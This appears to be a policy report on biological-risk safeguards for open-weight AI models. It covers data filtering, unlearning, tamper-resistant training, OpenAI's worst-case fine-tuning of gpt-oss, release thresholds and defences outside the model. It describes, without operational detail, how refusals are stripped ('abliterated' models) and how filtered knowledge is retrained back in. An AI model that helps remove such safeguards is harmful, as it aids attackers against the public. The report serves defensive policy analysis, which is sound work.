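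How much protection filtering training data provides depends on the attacker. An expert who knows which papers to look for can give them to the model. A beginner may not know what is missing, though a search tool could help them find some of it. Filtering should help least with a complete account on a public website and most with information that is hard to find or scattered across many sources, because an unfiltered model may have pieced it together during training.

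### How much biology to remove

A stricter filter removes more harmless research along with the hazardous material. Meng and Zhang measured this loss using CORD-19, a large collection of coronavirus papers. They searched it with three keyword lists: a short list of precise terms, a broader list of hand-picked biosafety terms, and a third that combined all the terms. They also used these lists, with some approximate matching, to screen 60 prompts, half of them harmful.

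| Keyword list | Share of CORD-19 removed | Harmful prompts caught (of 30) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and precise | 0.46% | 13 | 1 |
| Human-selected biosafety terms | 20.87% | 18 | 2 |
| All terms combined | 70.40% | 22 | 13 |

The third list caught four more harmful prompts than the second, but it also blocked 11 more harmless ones and lost another half of the papers. Even the strictest list missed eight harmful prompts. Sixty prompts are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern is what we would expect from keywords, which detect a subject much better than a danger.

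The removal figures measure only how much text the lists would remove. Meng and Zhang did not check which of the papers were hazardous or train a model on what remained, so we can't tell whether the strictest list would have produced a safer model. CORD-19 is also close to a worst case, because every paper in it is about viruses or something related. Most text in a general training collection is about other subjects, so the same lists would remove a much smaller share of it.

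That smaller share could still matter a great deal. If papers like these make up 1% of a training collection, the strictest list would remove only about 0.7% of it. Tests of mathematics, history or programming might show no change, even though the model would have lost 70% of its training material on coronaviruses. O'Brien and colleagues found that unrelated abilities did not suffer, which is encouraging for most users, but virologists need the related abilities.

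A provider of hosted models can serve virologists by exempting them from a filter. An open-weight developer cannot exempt individual users, because everyone downloads the same file. It could train a second, unfiltered model for vetted researchers, but it would have to pay for the training and then either host the model or trust the researchers to keep the weights secure.

Grading biological data by risk could make the choice less crude. SecureBio designed BioTIER to help decide which data to exclude, and to test refusals. It has three grades, each with a taxonomy, and SecureBio hopes the taxonomies will lead to a standard definition of high-risk biology. SecureBio aims to secure only "a narrow slice" of information, such as how to weaponise an agent.

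A developer could use the same grades to choose training data. It would leave the most dangerous material out of every model, reserve the middle grade, dual-use research, for models that only vetted scientists can use, and keep the rest. An open-weight model would then have to exclude dual-use research, while a hosted model restricted to vetted scientists could include it.

Grading would achieve more if it also determined who could obtain the data. An attacker can get round a filter by retraining the model on the missing material or supplying it in the prompt, but both methods require having the material. The filter is therefore only an inconvenience to an attacker who can find the material on a public website. If a repository releases it only to approved researchers, that restriction and the filter reinforce each other.

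Guerra cites human genome data as a precedent. Its custodians already use managed access to protect privacy, and legitimate research continues. She told Axios that drug companies keep much of their biological data private, and that she was more concerned about open data and tools, including those from universities. Managed access can do little about data that people have already copied widely, so it is more promising for new datasets than for the existing scientific literature.

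### When filtered knowledge comes back

The strongest warning about data filtering comes from biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Evo 2 is an open-weight model of this kind. Its developers were worried about misuse, so they left viruses that infect humans out of its training data.

The AI company Scale, working with SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and two universities, built BioRiskEval, a set of tests, to find out whether this worked. The tests measure how well a model handles viral genomes and predicts both the effects of mutations and how dangerous a virus is. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, about the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models.

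Just 50 steps of further training, which took less than an hour on a single chip, restored the missing ability. The researchers also examined the numbers that the model computes internally, without retraining it. These already contained useful signals about the forbidden tasks, and predictions based on them were about as good as those from unfiltered models.

One likely reason is that viruses resemble one another. A model trained on many genomes learns patterns that also apply to the ones its developers removed. Facts in text are often less predictable. For example, information about how to grow one organism may not help a model predict which temperature another needs. This could explain why filtered knowledge returned after 50 steps in Evo 2, while O'Brien and colleagues' language models resisted for thousands of steps. But the two teams measured different abilities in different ways, so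 the step counts aren't directly comparable.

The abilities that returned were also weak. The correlation between Evo 2's predictions and the real effects of mutations was only around 0.2, where 1 is perfect. Scale AI considers this far too unreliable for malicious use. If unfiltered models are also poor at the task, Evo 2 could match them without much hidden knowledge. BioRiskEval is good evidence that a filter can fail to remove the knowledge it targets, but much weaker evidence that Evo 2 is dangerous.

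Language models could make this kind of recovery easier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (2026) suggests that AI agents could help people without the necessary engineering skills retrain a biological model on the data its developers had filtered out. An attacker might then use one open-weight model to undo the safeguards of another. GovAI presents this as a possibility and does not report having observed it.

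### Changing the weights after training

Data filtering requires the developer to decide what to remove before an expensive training run. If the developer later finds that the filter missed something, it has to train the model again or accept the gap. Unlearning is meant to avoid this problem. The developer trains a finished model further so that it performs badly on hazardous subjects, while checking that its other abilities remain.

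It is hard to tell whether unlearning has deleted knowledge or just suppressed it, because the model fails a test of the subject either way. The difference appears only when someone retrains the model and measures how quickly the knowledge returns. If it returns after a few examples, most of it was probably still there. The hidden signals in Evo 2 show that a model can answer badly and still contain relevant information, even if it was never trained on the data.

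Tamper-resistant training tries to make hostile retraining fail. In the best-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the developer repeatedly simulates attacks that try to restore the dangerous behaviour during training, and adjusts the weights so that these attacks work less well. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that researchers usually measure success by how many steps of hostile training a safeguard withstands before the dangerous ability returns.

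| Safeguard | How it fared under further training | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Failed within a few steps | *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* |
| TAR | Resisted hundreds of steps | *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* |
| Data filtering in a language model | Substantial resistance at up to 10,000 steps | O’Brien and colleagues |
| Data filtering in Evo 2 | Missing ability returned after 50 steps | Scale |

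TAR was a large improvement on refusal training, but a few hundred training steps is a modest obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did more than ten times better than methods applied after training, which made the early results for those methods look much less impressive. A claim of resistance also covers only the attacks the researchers tried. An attacker can use different text, change the settings or continue for longer, and needs to succeed only once.

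The number of steps is an awkward measure because one step can involve a little text or a lot, and 50 steps on well-chosen examples may achieve more than 5,000 on poorly chosen ones. The total cost of an attack, including labour and materials, would be more informative, and tracking it would show how that cost falls over time. The Forum post argues that if an AI agent can do the engineering for an attacker, tamper resistance mainly makes the attack more expensive.

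Both approaches can also weaken a model's useful abilities. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that researchers have criticised unlearning and tamper-resistant designs for this or for being too easy to get round, but they think it is far too early to dismiss them. That seems fair, because a safeguard that adds a month of skilled work could stop the lone novice developers originally worried about, even if it wouldn't stop a state laboratory. But this benefit disappears if one skilled person removes the safeguard and uploads the modified model, as thousands have done with abliterated models.

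When weights are public, data filtering is harder to undo than refusal training, though it can still be undone. Removing refusals from a small model takes minutes and requires no knowledge of biology. To restore filtered knowledge, someone has to collect hazardous text, train the model on it and check that its answers are right, which is difficult without expertise. If they then published the retrained model, others could use it without repeating that work.

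### Where the work stood in 2026

Assessments from 2026 describe progress but no solution. The Forum post says that tamper resistance is improving but the barriers are "still frighteningly low". Guerra thinks tamper-resistant safeguards would be ideal, but told RAND it was unclear whether researchers would ever achieve them. She pointed out that people can tamper with closed models too. However, a hosted provider can respond when someone breaks a safeguard.

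In August, RAND (2026) included safeguards for open-source models among nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. It warned that some of the nine would take years to build and test, and that several would be less effective if the United States acted alone. The second problem clearly applies to open-weight safeguards, because careful data filtering by a US developer will not prevent much misuse if an equally capable unfiltered model is available from China.

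Few developers test their open-weight models in a way that would show whether such safeguards work. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to models that anyone can modify. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Developers followed all four practices for only one family, and followed none for most.

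In August 2025, OpenAI ran a demanding test in which it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, described in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. A developer could use the same approach to compare safeguards by training one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, attacking both with the same budget, and publishing how much dangerous ability each attack recovered. It would also need to repeat the test with web search switched on, since O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that a filtered model could look much safer without search than with it.

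## When should weights be released, and what protection is left afterwards?

OpenAI ran its worst-case test to help decide whether to publish gpt-oss. Other developers had mostly estimated the harm from an open-weight release by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. OpenAI objects that refusal rates describe only the version the developer ships, and one of its own results shows how misleading they can be. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, gpt-oss scored zero as shipped because it always refused. After OpenAI trained it further, it beat the expert baseline of about 20%.

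A release decision must therefore depend on what other people could turn the model into. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) breaks the decision into two questions. The first is whether an attacker could train the model to reach the company's High capability threshold, which concerns absolute risk, or the total danger. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology, which concerns marginal risk, or the risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and sources.

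### Playing the attacker

OpenAI imagined an attacker who had skilled engineers, expert data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and who could modify a model like gpt-oss but not build one. It then took the attacker's role, using its best in-house training methods. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning.

The team first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which nearly eliminated refusals with little loss of general ability. It then trained the model on biology questions and had it practice using a web browser, because browsing had improved earlier models' biology scores. It also had the model practice finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill on which it was furthest behind experts.

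For comparison, OpenAI used three open-weight models as released and a version of its hosted model o3 without refusals. The o3 version approximated what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a hosted model.

| Compared with | How the fine-tuned gpt-oss did |
|---|---|
| o3, on four in-house tests | One point better on one test, worse on the other three |
| o3, on four SecureBio tests | About the same on average |
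| DeepSeek-R1 with browsing, on the SecureBio tests | About 3–5 points better |
| Open-weight models, on the in-house tests | Usually the best, but with a clear lead on only one test |
| Human experts | Better on the long-form questions, worse at finding errors in protocols |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High. On most of the tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI judged the marginal risk small and published the weights in August 2025.

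The finding that gpt-oss was "no better than o3" is reassuring only if o3's own weights would have been safe to release. OpenAI had classified o3 as below High, yet o3 had already matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI had also treated ChatGPT agent as High only weeks before it released gpt-oss.

The true ceiling could also be higher than OpenAI found. The company acknowledges that its training sets were small and its software tools simple, and it did not try to restore the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the original training data. But it compared its own fine-tuned model with rival open-weight models as released, which probably makes the marginal risk look larger than it was.

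Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool. Neither requires a budget of millions, since web search and modified copies without refusals are both widely available. The specialist training, which only a well-funded attacker could afford, seems to have added less. Ordinary attackers could therefore have achieved much of OpenAI's worst case.

The study also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model with similar general ability. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training by about half and made no such cut for o4-mini, but the two did about equally well on biology. Halving the material apparently achieved little, which doesn't contradict the better results from removing it altogether.

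Finally, the test covers what could be done with the model in August 2025, but the weights will be available indefinitely. Users can later combine them with better software, better data or an AI agent that does the engineering. A developer whose model is just below a threshold at release should expect some users to raise it above the threshold later, so the release decision needs a safety margin. OpenAI's study includes no estimate of how large that margin should be.

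### Have later developers done the same?

The review by Paskov and colleagues suggests that few developers have followed OpenAI's example. The Chinese models Kimi K3 (from Moonshot) and GLM-5.3 (from Z.ai) are too recent for the review to cover, so it can't show whether their developers ran a worst-case test.

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks.

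Some of those tasks may have been reasonable to answer, but an attacker could have got help with them without removing any safeguards. The Next Web doesn't report that SaferAI trained the model further, so the results may understate how much help a determined user could get from it.

### Small steps that add up

It is sensible to measure marginal risk, because withholding a model protects almost nobody if an equally capable one is already free to download. But if many developers reason this way in turn, each can release a model slightly more capable than the last, and the small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

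In the earlier calculation, 100 people a year attempted an attack, and the highest tolerable risk was 0.04 added successes a year. Suppose each new open-weight model raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points over the previous one. Each release adds 0.01 successes a year, a quarter of the limit, so every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. But the fifth release takes the total to 0.05, which is over the limit.

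Something similar has happened to general capability. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among open-weight models, scores rose from 142.2 for DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) to 145.8 for Alibaba's Qwen3 (July), 146.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 (December), 148.2 for Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) and 151.6 for Kimi K2.6 (April). No step was larger than 3.7 points, and the margins of error are so wide that each model might have been no better than the one before. Yet the total increase was 9.4 points, more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

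The index doesn't measure biological risk, but the same thing could happen with biology tests. A developer who compares each model only with its nearest rival may never find a significant difference. Kimi K2.6 also scored above o3 (147.3), the hosted model OpenAI had used for comparison eight months earlier.

OpenAI's study gives the same warning and recommends that developers also consider absolute risk, in case a series of modest releases adds up to a dangerous level. Another remedy is to fix the baseline. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report compared its models with the tools available in 2023, so that the comparison would not become easier as rivals released stronger models. With a fixed baseline, however, a developer might have to withhold a model that adds nothing to what is already public. Absolute risk is the better guide to whether anyone should publish a model of a given strength,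 while marginal risk shows how much one developer would achieve by holding back.

### A head start of months

Safeguards on a hosted model can withhold a capability only until an open-weight model offers it. Epoch AI estimates that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones.

To get this figure, the researchers took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the latest date on which it would have matched the leading model. They counted a model as matching if it scored higher in at least 5% of the simulations they used to represent uncertainty in the scores. This is a lenient test, and the lag grew to six months when they required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the leading model's.

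The real lag is probably longer still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more heavily for the public tests. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Estimates for cybersecurity are in the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten. For biology, the only estimate is SaferAI's less precise "a few months", which covers one model.

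AISI describes the lag as preparation time in cybersecurity, because defenders with access to the best closed models can act before everyone else has similar abilities. A software company can use those months to find and fix flaws. Biological defences usually take longer. A few months might be enough to update DNA order screening, but not to develop a vaccine and vaccinate a population.

The safeguards may work for longer against people who can't run the largest models. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. However, many hosting services run large open-weight models for their customers, so a lack of hardware is a weak barrier.

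### The argument over open weights

Kimi K3 intensified the dispute in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model's near-frontier performance prompted the industry letter defending open weights. The letter had about 70 signatories at first and more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which prints the full text.

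The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Outsiders can also examine the models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and if a few dominate, each becomes a single point of failure. The signatories concede that modified versions of an open-weight model are hard to trace or reverse, but they oppose prohibition as a response.

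Research on biological safeguards supports the point about scrutiny. *Deep Ignorance* and BioRiskEval could test how long filtering lasts only by retraining the models, and two of the organisations involved, EleutherAI and Scale, signed the letter. Closed models also have serious weaknesses. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI's testing of Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 found hundreds of universal jailbreaks. But much of the research on open-weight safeguards used models with around 7 billion parameters, so such research doesn't require anyone to publish the weights of the most capable models.

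The letter's argument about defence is less convincing for biology, which it doesn't mention. Its example is cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders can use the same model to look for the same flaw. In his reply for Anthropic, Dario Amodei argues that biology may favour attackers. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. No published trial has shown that a model can provide that much help, but if a model could, giving it to defenders too would not make defence as fast as attack.

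The argument for restricting release above a risk threshold is that release is permanent. An open-weight developer that underestimates a model's risk can't take the weights back, so it should need stronger evidence of safety than a hosted provider does before releasing a model.

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. If its developer could not publish the weights, the policy would amount to a threshold for release. He does not call for a ban on open weights, and he describes open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He also opposes barring US businesses from using Chinese models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

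Critics see self-interest in such proposals. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that closed-model companies stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open weights, and that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who warn of regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. Anthropic sells access to closed models, but many of the letter's signatories also have a commercial interest, so self-interest doesn't show whose argument is right. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Microsoft rents out the servers. OpenAI signed the letter too, although Axios had grouped it with Anthropic two days earlier.

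The two sides mainly disagree about when to act, and they are closer than the headlines suggested. The letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If that means harm that has already happened, it is a poor rule for weights, which nobody can recall once they are released. If a demonstration in a pre-release test would also count, the signatories and Amodei want something similar.

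Any such rule would have to apply internationally, because a developer abroad could publish a model similar to one that a US developer had withheld. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological attacks because a pandemic would threaten it too. For now, the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover open-weight models even in the United States.

### Between open and closed

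*Beyond the Binary* argues against treating release as a choice between open and closed. One compromise is a hosted-only period, in which the developer runs a new model on its own servers, watches for misuse and publishes the weights later. This would give outside testers time to look for dangers the developer had missed. The hosted-only period would protect people only while no equivalent model was available elsewhere, so on current estimates it might be useful for several months to a year.

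In a staged release, the developer could publish smaller versions first, or give the full weights to vetted institutions before everyone else. The developer can learn something from the smaller versions about how people modify the model family, although these versions may lack the capability that causes concern. Vetted institutions can do research that requires the weights. But every extra copy adds another chance of a leak, and after a single leak the developer can no longer control who has the weights.

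NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends that developers of specialised biological tools match access to each tool's risk. It also asks funders to provide free or cheap computing to host the tools of developers who follow managed-access procedures. This would remove a practical reason for publishing weights, since an academic group can upload a file far more cheaply than it can run a service for years.

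Model repositories could also require a safety report before hosting a very capable model, or remove modified copies that outside testers had found dangerous. Hugging Face now lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News. Removing all of them would be too crude, since many are weak and some have legitimate uses. People could still share the files elsewhere, so these measures would mainly stop those who take whatever is easiest to find.

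A developer might also be able to train a model so that dangerous knowledge sits in a separate module, then publish the rest. Amodei mentions research on such modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio as a promising way to make open weights safer. Someone could still try to train the knowledge back in, so the published model would need the same worst-case test as any other.

### Protection outside the model

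Once capable weights are public, much of the remaining protection comes from measures that don't involve the model. RAND's strategy of August 2026 combines nine measures, because an attacker can get past any single one. It addresses extreme events, at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, as its lead author Steph Guerra explains in an interview with RAND (2026).

RAND's approach relies on restrictions mainly against lone individuals, and tries to deter well-funded groups and states by making an attack more costly or easier to trace. The right-hand column below is inferred from how each measure works.

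| Measures | Whom they mainly affect | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Three that restrict dangerous information and AI tools | Lone individuals | Weaker for released models, still useful for data and tools that are not yet public |
| One that expands screening of products and customers | Lone individuals and small groups | Still works |
| Three that provide early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | Well-funded groups and states | Still work |
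| Two that monitor AI use and share warning signs | Resourceful attackers who get round other barriers | Monitoring covers only hosted models, but sharing still works |

Attribution means working out who carried out an attack. It can deter a government that fears retaliation, but it has less effect on someone who expects to die or wants to be known for the attack. Axios notes that RAND also treats public-health preparedness as a deterrent. An attacker has less to gain if the authorities would detect and contain an outbreak quickly.

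Sharing warning signs matters more when a developer can't see how people use its model. An equipment purchase, an unusual DNA order and a suspicious question to a hosted model may each look harmless. Together they could justify an investigation, but the supplier, the DNA company and the AI provider each see only one of them. RAND argues that no single company, agency or country can build the shared system needed to connect them.

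DNA screening is a safeguard at the step where a digital design becomes physical material. The new US rules on synthetic DNA orders could make it harder for a buyer rejected by one company to try another, but they may not apply to foreign suppliers. In *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense also calls for screening at cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, and on benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

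Screening orders against fixed lists of dangerous sequences has a further weakness, the Commission warns, because AI-designed sequences can evade it. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls such lists insufficient for a world in which people can easily design new organisms, though it considered that ability well beyond the best AI systems at the time. A lone novice would more probably try to copy a known pathogen, which a list can catch. A state programme could design something new or make the DNA itself instead of ordering it.

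AI can also weaken several layers at once. Guerra lists help with bypassing biosecurity controls among the main risks, along with help making weapons and the design of new ones. If the same unrestricted model helps an attacker plan and get past a supplier's checks, the two barriers are not independent, and multiplying their failure rates would overstate the combined protection. The forecasters who expected safeguards to remove about 90% of the added risk also assumed that developers kept their weights private.

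Trained scientists at real institutions can pass a customer check and may already have the materials. Sequence screening could still catch an order for a listed pathogen, and colleagues might notice something wrong. If both fail, early warning and rapid response can limit an outbreak, whoever caused it and whichever model they used. But these measures work only after people have fallen ill, and they do much less against a toxin, which doesn't spread from person to person.
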